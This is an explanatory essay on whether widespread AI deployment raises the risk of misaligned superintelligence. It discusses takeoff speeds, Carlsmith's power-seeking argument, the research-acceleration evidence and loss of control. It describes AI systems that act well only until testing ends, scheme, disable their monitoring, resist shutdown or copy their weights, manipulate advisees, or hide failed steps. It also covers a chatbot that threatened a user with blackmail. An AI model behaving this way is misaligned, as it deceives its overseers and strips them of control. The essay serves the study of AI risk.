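# Does widespread deployment of capable AI increase the risk of misaligned superintelligence?

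## What the question asks

Most people who use artificial intelligence use a general-purpose model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text and other data so that it can answer questions, write software or carry out longer pieces of work. Use has grown very quickly. OpenAI's ChatGPT alone has about 1.2 billion weekly users, according to *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026).

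Some researchers worry that a future, far more capable AI could escape human control and permanently take power from humanity. It is not obvious that this worry has anything to do with the 1.2 billion users. A model does not become more powerful when a student uses it for help with an essay or a firm uses it to sort invoices. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set during training, and ordinary use does not change them.

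The question is whether the spread of useful AI makes a catastrophe from misaligned superintelligence more likely, including if AI improves steadily without a sudden jump. Deployment, the step from building a system to using it, is part of one of the most detailed arguments that such a catastrophe could happen. The answer depends largely on what the terms in the question mean and on what one compares the spread with.

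### Deployment, misalignment and goals

Deployment means putting a trained AI system to real use. In *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, Joseph Carlsmith (2021) says it happens when a system leaves development and testing and gains influence over the real world, whether directly or through people who follow its instructions. Carlsmith treats this as a single point for simplicity, though in practice people often hand over influence gradually.

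Deployment is external when customers or the public use the system, and internal when only its developer does. A laboratory whose own model writes its code and runs its experiments has deployed that model, even if nobody outside has heard of it. So a developer can hold back a product and still have the system in use. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped to produce, names AI research as one of the sensitive settings for deployment, alongside critical infrastructure. Carlsmith also describes "unintentional deployment", in which a system breaks out of its test environment and gains influence that its developers never meant to give it.

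A misaligned system is disposed to act against what its developers or users intend. A factual error, such as giving the wrong date for a battle, doesn't by itself make a system misaligned. Bengio and colleagues describe an early version of a leading chatbot that told a user it could blackmail, hack and expose them. They count it as misaligned because it produced output that no one intended, but it could have made the threat in that one conversation without working towards any goal.

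The further property is goal-directedness. A goal-directed system tends to bring about some outcome across varied circumstances, and finds new means when the old ones fail. Even quite simple systems can be both goal-directed and misaligned. Bengio and colleagues recount an experiment in which researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot. The researchers had wanted it to collect the coin, but it had learned to go to that location. Nobody could have told the difference during training, since both goals produced the same behaviour.

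A misaligned superintelligence would be an AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task and pursues an aim its developers did not intend. The worry is that it could pursue that aim with more skill than the people trying to correct it have.

### Fast and slow takeoff

Researchers call the rise from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence "takeoff". A fast takeoff happens within days to months, too quickly for society to respond. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it more narrowly. According to a summary by AI Impacts, a research group, his fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. People usually imagine a fast takeoff happening through an AI that designs a better AI, which then designs an even better one.

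Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, proposed a different test in 2018, based on the world economy. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. An economy that grows at 3% a year takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. Even a slow takeoff would therefore mean far faster growth than the world economy has ever had. A slow takeoff would also not necessarily come later. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”*, an online essay, argues that a smooth takeoff could well come sooner than an abrupt one.

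Unlike Bostrom's test, Christiano's ties takeoff speed to deployment, because AI can double world output only if firms and governments put it to work. A slow takeoff in this sense therefore includes years in which widely deployed systems short of superintelligence do a great deal of the work. That would give any effects of deployment on the risk time to build up. If takeoff instead happened in one laboratory over a week, earlier chatbot use would matter much less, though it could still have helped pay for the laboratory. Output is an imperfect measure, because people could lose control of a system before its effects appeared in the growth figures.

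Carlsmith's argument assumes none of five claims about AI takeoff that are often made together: that AI capabilities rise quickly, that the rise breaks with past trends, that it leaves one actor far ahead of the rest, that AI-driven feedback powers it, and that a single system repeatedly improves itself. Any of these would affect the danger, but Carlsmith disagrees with the many readers who assume that the danger depends on a fast takeoff.

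### Where deployment enters the argument for catastrophe

Carlsmith's argument concerns systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy, engineering or persuasion. They make and carry out plans on the basis of a model of the world. And that model represents, with reasonable accuracy, what gaining power over people would achieve. This is a lower bar than superintelligence, since a system can clear it while lagging behind people in many other things. The argument then runs through six premises, each of which takes the earlier ones as given, with 2070 as the end date:

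1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems.
2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them.
3. It is much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways, on any input they would meet once deployed, than to build systems that would do so but still look attractive to deploy.
4. Some deployed systems meet inputs on which they do seek power, with very large effects. Carlsmith's marker is more than a trillion dollars of damage.
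5. This power-seeking grows, across all the systems together, until practically all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it destroys humanity's long-term potential.

In 2021, Carlsmith gave each premise a rough probability and estimated about a 5% chance that all of them hold, then raised the estimate to more than 10% in May 2022. Carlsmith calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable, and the breakdown into premises is more useful than the number.

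Deployment plays a different role in each of the middle premises. In the second, it is something people want. In the third, it sets the standard for alignment, because the system must behave well on every input it would encounter in use, and wide use brings a greater variety of inputs than any laboratory can test. In the fourth, it gives the system contact with the world, without which a system with a dangerous disposition does little harm unless it escapes on its own.

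The third premise matters most here, and Carlsmith immediately raises an obvious objection to it. People avoid dangerous products, so it is unclear why anyone would deploy an AI that is going to seek power. People would not fly if engineers could not build planes that stayed in the air, and a cleaning robot that killed cats would not sell. After the crashes of its 737 MAX, Boeing bore direct costs of roughly $20 billion, and customers cancelled orders worth tens of billions more.

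Carlsmith accepts most of this. A plainly misaligned AI is not useful, and even careless firms test their products. But this shows only that buyers and developers will reject systems they see misbehave. Systems whose faults appear only under untested conditions will pass along with the aligned ones. A system that can recognise a test, and whose aims deployment would serve, has a reason to behave well until the test is over. Reasonable people may approve it because they believe it is safe, expect any failures to be small and containable, or fear that a competitor will release something worse. Each release may add only a little risk, most of which falls on people who had no say in it.

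Carlsmith illustrates how strong the temptation to use capable AI could be by imagining that scientists have bred chimpanzees cleverer than people. The chimpanzees will design vaccines or win elections in return for food and entertainment. When a pandemic comes, the pressure to use them becomes very hard to resist, and each use gives them more influence and new opportunities. Carlsmith stipulates that the chimpanzees do not care about being helpful, but whether trained AI systems resemble them in this is disputed. The effect of competitive pressure is also uncertain. Carlsmith points out that drug companies also race to be first to market, and that regulation, legal liability and market forces seem to have kept that race from ruining safety.

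Carlsmith's premises are about deploying the dangerous systems themselves, so they do not establish whether the spread of earlier, weaker systems increases the risk. Today's use can increase it only by changing the later systems or the world into which they arrive.

### Three ways the risk could rise

Deployment could bring superintelligence sooner, make it more likely to have unwanted goals, or make it harder to stop. It helps to write the risk over some fixed period, say the next twenty years, as a product:

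$$R = P(S) \times P(M \mid S) \times P(D \mid S, M)$$

Here S means that someone builds a superintelligence within the period, M that it is misaligned and goal-directed, and D that people fail to stop it before they lose power permanently. The bars mean "given that". Deployment might pay for faster development and so raise the first factor. It might raise the second if customers want products that pursue objectives with little supervision, or if developers train on users' reactions. It might raise the third by giving AI systems more access, or by leaving people less able to manage without them. A policy could raise one of these factors while lowering another.

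The effect of the first factor depends on the period considered. Over twenty years, faster progress makes superintelligence more likely to arrive within the period. Over two hundred, it may arrive either way, in which case an earlier date adds risk only if people would have used the lost years to make the system safer or society better prepared. The value of those years is disputed. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* reconstructs an argument it attributes to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. One step in that argument is that time during takeoff is more valuable than time before it, so it makes sense to give up some of the earlier time to get more of the later. On that view, an early start could be worthwhile, but it seems unwise if safety research can make most of its progress on today's systems or without any systems at all.

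The third factor depends on more than intelligence. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses "control" to mean the set of actions a system can actually carry out with its present tools, access and permissions. In Luuk's account, a superintelligence causes a rapid catastrophe only if it has, or quickly gains, the necessary knowledge and control. New physical technology requires experiments, which take time however clever the experimenter is. This delay is avoided in what Luuk calls a "disaster waiting to happen", where the knowledge already exists and equipment capable of catastrophe is already in place behind a narrow authorisation barrier. Deployment can create that situation before a superintelligence exists.

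Luuk also ran simulations in which artificial agents of differing intelligence search for useful discoveries. In a purely digital setting, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as a regular one. With compulsory authorisation steps added, it finished 2.8 times as fast. But the model treats each authorisation step as a fixed delay, while real barriers consist of people and software that a superintelligence might deceive or break. The results therefore suggest that barriers are worth caring about, but they are not evidence that barriers would hold.

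### Active and passive loss of control

Bengio and colleagues use "loss of control" for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely hard or impossible. They call it active when AI systems act to undermine human control, for instance by disabling the software that monitors them or resisting shutdown. They call it passive when people rely on AI so heavily for important functions, such as making decisions, that they can no longer exercise control, even though no AI is trying to take over. Researchers use "gradual disempowerment" for a slow, society-wide version of passive loss of control.

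A ministry might be unable to switch off its benefits system for either of two reasons. The system may have copied itself elsewhere, or it may be one that would shut down at once, but nobody on the staff still knows how to pay the pensions without it.

According to Bengio and colleagues, the active form requires an AI with sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives it the opportunity to do so. They describe that environment by how critical the surrounding systems are, what access the AI has, and what it has permission to do. An AI with access to cloud computing could set up new computing resources or copy its own weights elsewhere, opportunities that a customer service chatbot doesn't have. The passive form doesn't require a harmful propensity, so it can happen without a misaligned superintelligence and falls outside a strict reading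 of the question. It still affects the answer, because people who already depend on AI would struggle to stop a misaligned system if one appeared later.

Expert opinion on all this varies greatly. Bengio and colleagues trace the disagreement to differing forecasts of what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave and how people will deploy it. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) found a similar pattern in *Why They Disagree*. They used a set of language models to break down the opinions of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast into separate premises, and compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. The two sides disagreed mainly about forecasts and about what causes what, and rarely about present facts.

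One of the pairs disagrees in a way that bears on deployment. Computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy agree about the current state of the technology and agree that human extinction would be unacceptable. LeCun expects gradual, iterative development to produce countermeasures, and breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for any one actor to gain a lasting advantage. Yampolskiy holds that an existential failure allows no second chance. If LeCun is right, the spread of AI helps keep it safe. Podcast guests are hardly a representative sample of experts, but the disagreement is real, and more agreement about today's models would not remove it.

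### Compared with what?

To claim that deployment increases the risk is to compare it with some alternative, and people often leave the alternative out.

One possible baseline is a world with no AI development. Compared with that world, deployment almost trivially increases the risk, because there is no superintelligence without development and anything that helps development adds risk. A second baseline is the same development with the models kept inside laboratories, which isolates the effect of external use. This baseline is somewhat artificial, because a laboratory without customers would have trouble paying for the same development. It also includes some deployment, because the developer would still use its models internally. A third baseline is a slower and narrower release, with fewer customers, fewer permissions or a later date. This is the closest of the three to a choice that companies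 and governments actually face.

Suppose a model hides the steps that failed when it works unsupervised, and its developer's testers miss this. If the developer releases the model to thousands of firms, some of them notice, and the developer corrects the problem before it builds a successor. The sales also speed up the developer's research, and the firms connect the model to their payment systems. If the developer releases the model to fifty firms with tight permissions, they find most of the same problems, and the effects on research and payment systems are negligible. If the developer keeps the model to itself, the fault goes unnoticed and the model helps to build the next one. The figures below are invented only to show how the comparison works.

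| Course taken | Superintelligence arrives | Misaligned, if it arrives | Not stopped, if misaligned | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI development | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| Laboratory use only | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 4.0% |
| Narrow release | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.40 | 2.8% |
| Wide release | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 3.6% |

Wide release carries more risk than no development or narrow release, but less than laboratory use only. A small change in the numbers could alter this order. If the extra users had reduced the chance of misalignment to 0.09 instead of 0.12, wide release would have carried a 2.7% risk, slightly less than narrow release.

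## How deployment speeds up AI development

In the invented figures above, the chance that superintelligence arrives within the period is 0.60 with wide release and 0.50 without it. Deployment could raise the chance through four feedback loops. Customers bring in money for chips and training, and they leave records of their work that developers can train on. A developer's own staff use AI to build the next AI, and a successful product pushes rivals to move faster. The evidence is strongest for the third loop, using AI for AI research, which also depends least on outside customers.

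### Money from customers

A developer sells subscriptions or charges firms for each request, and spends the income on chips, electricity and researchers. With more chips, it can train larger models and test more ideas. Better models then attract new customers, and existing customers pay to use them for harder work. Investors who expect these sales provide money earlier, in return for a share of later income.

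ChatGPT has passed 100 million paying subscribers, who would bring in $24 billion a year if each paid $20 a month. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025, or about fifteenfold over the two years. Early in 2026 it was growing fast enough to increase eightfold in a year. Part of this acceleration comes from the rising share of revenue going to Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about ten times a year and OpenAI's three to four times, so total growth speeds up as Anthropic's share rises, even if neither company's growth does.

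Growth like this can't go on for long, since growing tenfold a year for three years means growing a thousandfold. Free models also hold prices down. And serving customers takes up chips that could otherwise be used for training. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies publish how they divide their computing power. In its made-up sample disclosure, 19% serves customers and 64% goes to research and training aimed at more capable models. If real companies divide theirs similarly, customers and investors are paying mostly for development.

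### Records of use

A model learns from a conversation only if the developer later trains on a record of it. Suppose a programmer asks a model to fix a bug, the model's fix fails the program's tests, and the programmer then corrects it by hand. The record gives the developer a realistic task, a correct answer and tests that can automatically score new attempts. The developer can use all three in reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat behaviour that scores well. The next model does better on such tasks, so more programmers use it and produce harder examples to train on.

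Privacy rules and contracts limit how much developers can train on customer data, and many businesses forbid it. Developers can also create their own practice tasks, particularly in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answers. In their sample disclosure, Larsen and Dean assume that 2% of the compute serving customers, or about 0.4% of the company's total compute, produces material that feeds back into training, including material that the developer paraphrases first. The 2% figure is a placeholder, and compute may be a poor measure of how useful the records are, since a few thousand hard tasks from real work could teach a model more than millions of easy ones. Training on customer data plausibly speeds up AI development, but there is much less evidence of the size of this effect than there is for money or research.

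### AI doing AI research

Developers use their models to write code, set up experiments and analyse the results. This work produces better ways to design and train models, and the resulting models are better research assistants. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In an October securities filing, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote over 90% of the code the company added in September, and that engineers were each adding more than 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

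A forty-five-fold increase in code produces a much smaller increase in research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and AI makes it instant, the researcher's output at most doubles, because the other half of the work takes as long as before. Another limit, according to a comment on an analysis of this problem by Thomas Kwa, is that people come across good product ideas about as often as before, even though faster coding lets them test more.

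In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and outsiders have usually overestimated their training compute. This weakens the simple picture in which revenue drives progress by paying for ever larger training runs. Kaplan nevertheless calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work, even when the final training run is modest.

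The best outside evidence on the research loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They examined internal data, interviewed about fifteen employees, and estimated that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

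The public evidence for this acceleration is an index that combines scores from many tests. Scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same scores give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from every developer. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative before publication. The public scores alone support some acceleration, but readers have to trust METR's judgement for the factor of two, and even more for the 80%.

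If the factor of two is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than that. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Capability grows partly because developers use more training compute and partly because their algorithms make better use of it. In a simple version of the calculation, algorithms normally supply a share $s$ of this growth, and compute supplies the rest at an unchanged rate. If algorithmic progress then becomes $a$ times as fast, overall growth becomes

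$$sa + (1 - s)$$

times as fast. For this to equal 2, $a$ must be $1 + 1/s$. That is 3 if algorithms supply half of the growth and 2.5 if they supply two thirds.

To allow for uncertainty, Cotra assumes that algorithmic progress must become 2 to 3 times as fast. That progress requires both labour and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally and the supply of chips grows no faster than before, progress rises only with the square root of labour, so labour must become 4 to 9 times as productive. Researchers also use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster, so Cotra estimates that labour must become roughly 10 times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times.

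Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions the assumption about chips. A company whose researchers suddenly get through more work has a strong incentive to give them more chips for experiments. Tadepalli uses a formula in which

$$\text{algorithmic progress} \propto L^{0.55} \times C^{0.45},$$

where $L$ is research labour and $C$ is the compute for experiments. To make progress 2.5 times as fast through labour alone, labour would have to rise 5.3 times. If compute rises in step with it, 2.5 times as much of each is enough. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. This need not contradict METR's finding about training compute, since chips for experiments can be a separate item. It would also mean that money from customers and investors matters more to the research loop than METR's 80% suggests.

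The research loop might affect whether superintelligence is misaligned, as well as when it arrives. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) describes ways an AI that does AI research could pass its misalignment on to its successors. This requires an AI that is highly capable, already misaligned and inclined to scheme, meaning that it pursues its own goals covertly. The paper assumes these conditions, and the original misalignment would have to come from something other than the research loop.

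### Pressure from rivals

When one company's product succeeds, its competitors start losing customers and investors. They can respond by releasing their own products sooner, raising their budgets, or cutting tests short. The first company then has to respond in turn. Competition can also push customers to give AI wider access to their systems.

ChatGPT is the obvious historical example. According to the scientist Michael Nielsen's *ASI existential risk* (2025), its success helped start a furious race towards superintelligence, backed by enormous sums. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies say there is still "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration. Anthropic has argued that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing (quoted in Downes, *We Must Pace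 the Frontier*, 2026).

This testimony comes from people with a stake in the matter, since a company that wants to keep going has an incentive to say that stopping alone is pointless. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, but points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market flotation. The testimony also doesn't show how many weeks of testing a company has given up because of a rival.

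Competition restricts what outsiders can learn. Anthropic said it redacted METR's assessment to remove information that could speed up other developers. Its public account was also more reassuring than its private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. In a private version, the company thought it plausible that the pace had more than doubled, and METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had crossed its early-warning threshold.

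Governments can interrupt the race, because a rule that binds everyone removes the disadvantage of going slowly. *‘All Together Now’ in AI* (Parekh, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted OpenAI's. In September, when Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind agreed in public within a day, though public agreement is weak evidence that a company will slow down.

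### What faster progress costs safety work

Suppose people expect AI to reach a dangerous level in two years, and safety researchers need those two years to prepare. If AI then doubles the speed of AI research, the dangerous system arrives after one year, when safety researchers working at their old pace have done only half of the work. If AI doubles their speed as well, they finish in time. If it makes them only one and a half times as fast, they still have six months of work left, measured at their old pace.

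More generally, if progress that was going to take $T$ years speeds up by a factor $a$, and safety work speeds up by a factor $b$, the safety work lost is

$$T\left(1 - \frac{b}{a}\right)$$

years at the old pace. The ratio of the two speeds decides the outcome, and a fast pace does no damage by itself if safety work keeps up.

AI may not help safety research as much as it helps with the tasks METR measured, which had clear criteria for success. Safety research includes plenty of such tasks, but researchers also have to establish things like whether a model is concealing something, and they have no known correct answers to check against. Passing a law or watching how a system behaves over a year of use still takes about as long as it ever did. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Eli Lifland doubts that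 researchers are within a year or two of knowing with high confidence how to align a superintelligence, even with AI to help them.

Still, companies partly choose how to divide their compute between safety and capabilities research. In Larsen and Dean's sample disclosure, 4% of compute goes to research that does not advance capabilities and 64% to research that does. A company with that split could double its safety experiments with only another 4% of its compute.

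### Safety work that helps AI sell

Nielsen argues that some work meant to reduce the danger has helped bring it closer. The main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people judge a model's answers and training makes the kinds they prefer more likely. Paul Christiano developed it from the mid-2010s onwards as a way to align AI. Earlier chatbots were often offensive. This technique made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT set off the race.

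Nielsen expects this to continue. Alignment research keeps each generation of AI acceptable to customers and governments, which makes it easier to sell and to invest in. Nielsen calls such work "market-supplied safety" because companies will pay for it whether or not anyone worries about extinction. Nobody has the same incentive to pay for the other things safety requires, such as better governance and defences against dangerous technologies. Nielsen also thinks superintelligence would be dangerous even under perfect control, because it would give whoever controlled it enormous destructive power. Militaries and criminals could also adapt the techniques used to make polite assistants to build far less restrained systems.

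Some readers replied that an uncontrolled superintelligence would clearly be worse. Nielsen does not dispute that alignment may be necessary, but compares it to a swimmer's arm strength, which helps up to a point and then gets in the way if the swimmer trains nothing else. The safety researcher Steve Byrnes argued that if a single AI is going to end up dominating the world, its alignment settles nearly everything, so alignment is the goal. Nielsen answered that companies would do alignment work anyway, and that this research has probably brought AI capable of dominating the world nearer, though it may also have made it less likely that a single AI will do so.

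That answer creates a problem for Nielsen's own argument. If companies would do the alignment work anyway, one more researcher doing it speeds up development only a little. Nielsen can fairly say that the researcher would do more good elsewhere, but it is harder to say that the researcher does much harm. Likewise, if some other method would have made chatbots presentable a year later, human feedback brought the race forward by a year at most.

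Alignment work may raise the chance that superintelligence arrives within the period, but it should lower the chance that superintelligence is misaligned if it does arrive. For example, if alignment work raises the chance of arrival by a fifth, from 0.50 to 0.60, it must cut the chance of misalignment by more than a sixth, from 0.20 to below about 0.167, to reduce the overall risk of misaligned superintelligence. A technique that only makes a model more pleasant might well not achieve that, while one that reliably removed hidden aims easily would. Nielsen's worry about what people would do with an obedient superintelligence is serious, but it is about misuse rather than misalignment.

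### Can release and development come apart?

Much of this acceleration comes from internal deployment. Anthropic could keep using Claude to help design the next Claude even if it had no customers. The acceleration becomes clear when unreleased models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that a person who looked only at released models could argue that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump.

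Anthropic's decisions in late November 2026 show that a company can stop releasing models without stopping development, and can slow development while still selling existing models. Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its filters against misuse, but research continued. Separately, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, while customers kept using the existing ones. It also promised to wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on more capable AI, and proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news (Parekh 2026, *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*).

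Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because smaller experiments continue during the six weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's takeoff model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delay is longer than a single wait because the rule applies to every new frontier model, but it stays small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers the 14 days hopelessly inadequate. These estimates depend on a forecasting model that could be badly wrong. But if they are even roughly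 right, holding back a product or a training run does little to slow a company whose researchers keep working with their AI tools.

In the short run, serving more customers could even slow AI development. Larsen and Dean propose moving chips from capabilities research to other uses, including serving customers. In their example, customers' share of compute rises from 19% to 51%, and the share for capabilities research falls from 64% to 19%. They roughly estimate that a somewhat stricter version, which caps capabilities research at 15% from January 2027, would delay an explosive rise in AI capabilities by a year. That is a far longer delay than they could expect from a six-week pause in training, and the public would have more AI to use in the meantime.

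Over several years, AI companies would find it harder to do without customers. Investors fund them ahead of revenue because they expect it to come, and would eventually stop funding a company that never sold anything. A government or a very rich owner could replace those investors, and development could then continue in secret, which has its own dangers. But for the companies now in the lead, external deployment pays for the chips and salaries that the research loop needs. Deployment has probably brought superintelligence closer, mainly through money and competition, and a brief halt to releases would not undo that.

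The research loop could also end gradual progress. Suppose one generation of AI takes twelve months to build, and each new generation halves the time needed to build the next. The following generations take six months, three months, and so on, so any number of them would fit within two years. But if each generation also needs twice as much research as the one before, because good ideas are getting harder to find, the extra work cancels out the doubled speed, and every generation takes twelve months.

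Nobody knows which of these is closer to the truth. Cotra calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But METR also found that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. If the acceleration does compound, years of gradual deployment could end in a fast takeoff inside one company. By then customers would already have helped pay for it, and what they did next would make little difference to its pace.

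## Whether deployment alone gives a model goals

Making superintelligence arrive sooner is dangerous mainly if it is likely to be misaligned, and it is not obvious how customers could affect that likelihood. Growing from a thousand users to a million overnight does not itself change a model's weights, so if the model had no goals of its own before, the new users have not given it any.

A language model takes in text and computes how probable each possible continuation is. In symbols, it computes

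$$p_\theta(y \mid x),$$

where $\theta$ is the weights, $x$ is everything the model has received, and $y$ is a possible output. A million users supply a million different values of $x$, but they all share the same $\theta$.

In AI development, learning and acting are usually separate. The training algorithm adjusts the weights, and the trained system then acts in the world without learning from it. This can seem odd because people learn by doing and expect anything with a lot of experience to be changed by it. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, regards that expectation as carried over from biology.

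In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads or hears about ten pages a day, or roughly two million tokens (words or parts of words) a year. They expected future models to train on about a trillion tokens, which would take that worker 500,000 years (the essay gives five million, apparently a slip). They conclude that training will fix many of a model's basic capabilities before anyone uses it. This is a good argument about capabilities but a weaker one about goals, because a single sentence can tell a model what to do with the chemistry it already knows, even though it is far too short to teach the model chemistry.

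### What use does change

In the products on sale in late 2026, the model is only one part of the system, and the other parts can change from day to day.

The prompt is the text the model receives, including the developer's standing instructions and the user's request. A request to find the cheapest flight to Lisbon gives the model an objective that lasts only as long as the request stays in the prompt. Many assistants also store notes about their users and insert those notes into later prompts, so an assistant may behave quite differently after six months with the same person, even if its weights haven't changed.

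The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and repeated turns. In a chat window, a model can explain how to fix a program, but with a scaffold it can also open its files, change them, run the tests, read the results and try again. The model and scaffold together make an agent, a system that chooses and carries out many steps towards an objective with little human direction.

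Developers also replace the model itself. The product may keep its name, so customers who think they have used one assistant for two years may have used several sets of weights. The large general-purpose assistants mostly run on versions whose weights stay the same until the next update, although a developer could retrain a model every night on the day's conversations. One practical reason for keeping the weights fixed, according to Drexler, is that developers can test a stable product thoroughly before they release it.

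Stored memory is the hardest case for the objection. Suppose a firm tells an agent to keep server costs down. The agent writes a note for its later sessions that maintenance restarts are expensive and should be avoided. Months later, the agent treats the note as an instruction in a new session and keeps postponing a restart that would have installed a security fix. Nobody asked for this or trained the model to do it, so use alone has produced an unwanted objective. The problem is fairly manageable, since it affects a single firm and the note is in a text file that anyone can read and delete. The note also has this effect only because training produced a model that follows such notes. Still, the objection holds without exception only for the weights, and the system that acts in the world also includes the stored memory.

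### Capability without long-term aims

If deployment doesn't give a model goals, they must come from training or from people's instructions. Several researchers have argued that even very capable AI could work without long-term goals of its own.

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticised the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI, for assuming that any advanced AI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reproduces the argument, which uses Google Maps as an example. Google Maps scores possible routes on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can ask for another, and the program gains nothing by tricking the driver. Karnofsky calls this a tool. In his account, tools and agents both calculate which action would do best on some measure,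 given their data. They differ only in the next step, when a tool explains the result to a person and an agent takes the action.

A reader of the argument replied with mock code for a program that works out how to achieve peace on earth and invites the user to press Enter. Two years later, only crickets are left. The joke illustrates a real weakness, because a person who approves a plan without understanding it provides very little protection. Other readers pointed out that anyone with a good tool could easily turn it into an agent.

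Karnofsky also expected that programmers could separate the calculation from the action. A language model has no list of scored options for a person to inspect, but without tools it can still only produce text. A firm can add the tools in an afternoon, so whether the model is a tool or an agent depends partly on how the firm deploys it.

Even a system that only gives advice could do harm by manipulating the people it advises. Drexler argues that the risk depends on what developers optimise the system for. If training rewards the system whenever its client's business grows, it also rewards manipulating the client into accepting the advice. Training that rewards accurate forecasts of each option's consequences does not encourage this manipulation.

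Drexler more broadly proposes thinking of advanced AI as a collection of services. A translation service, for example, turns one text into another and then stops. It might draw on superhuman knowledge of history and psychology without planning beyond the current page. Optimising it more strongly for translation would make it less likely to do other things, since unrelated abilities use computing power, just as, in Drexler's comparison, a race car cannot carry a busload of passengers. Other services could design new ones, so AI research could speed up without any single system improving itself. Services could also compete, with one proposing a plan and another looking for its flaws, and there would be no reason to regard the whole collection as one agent.

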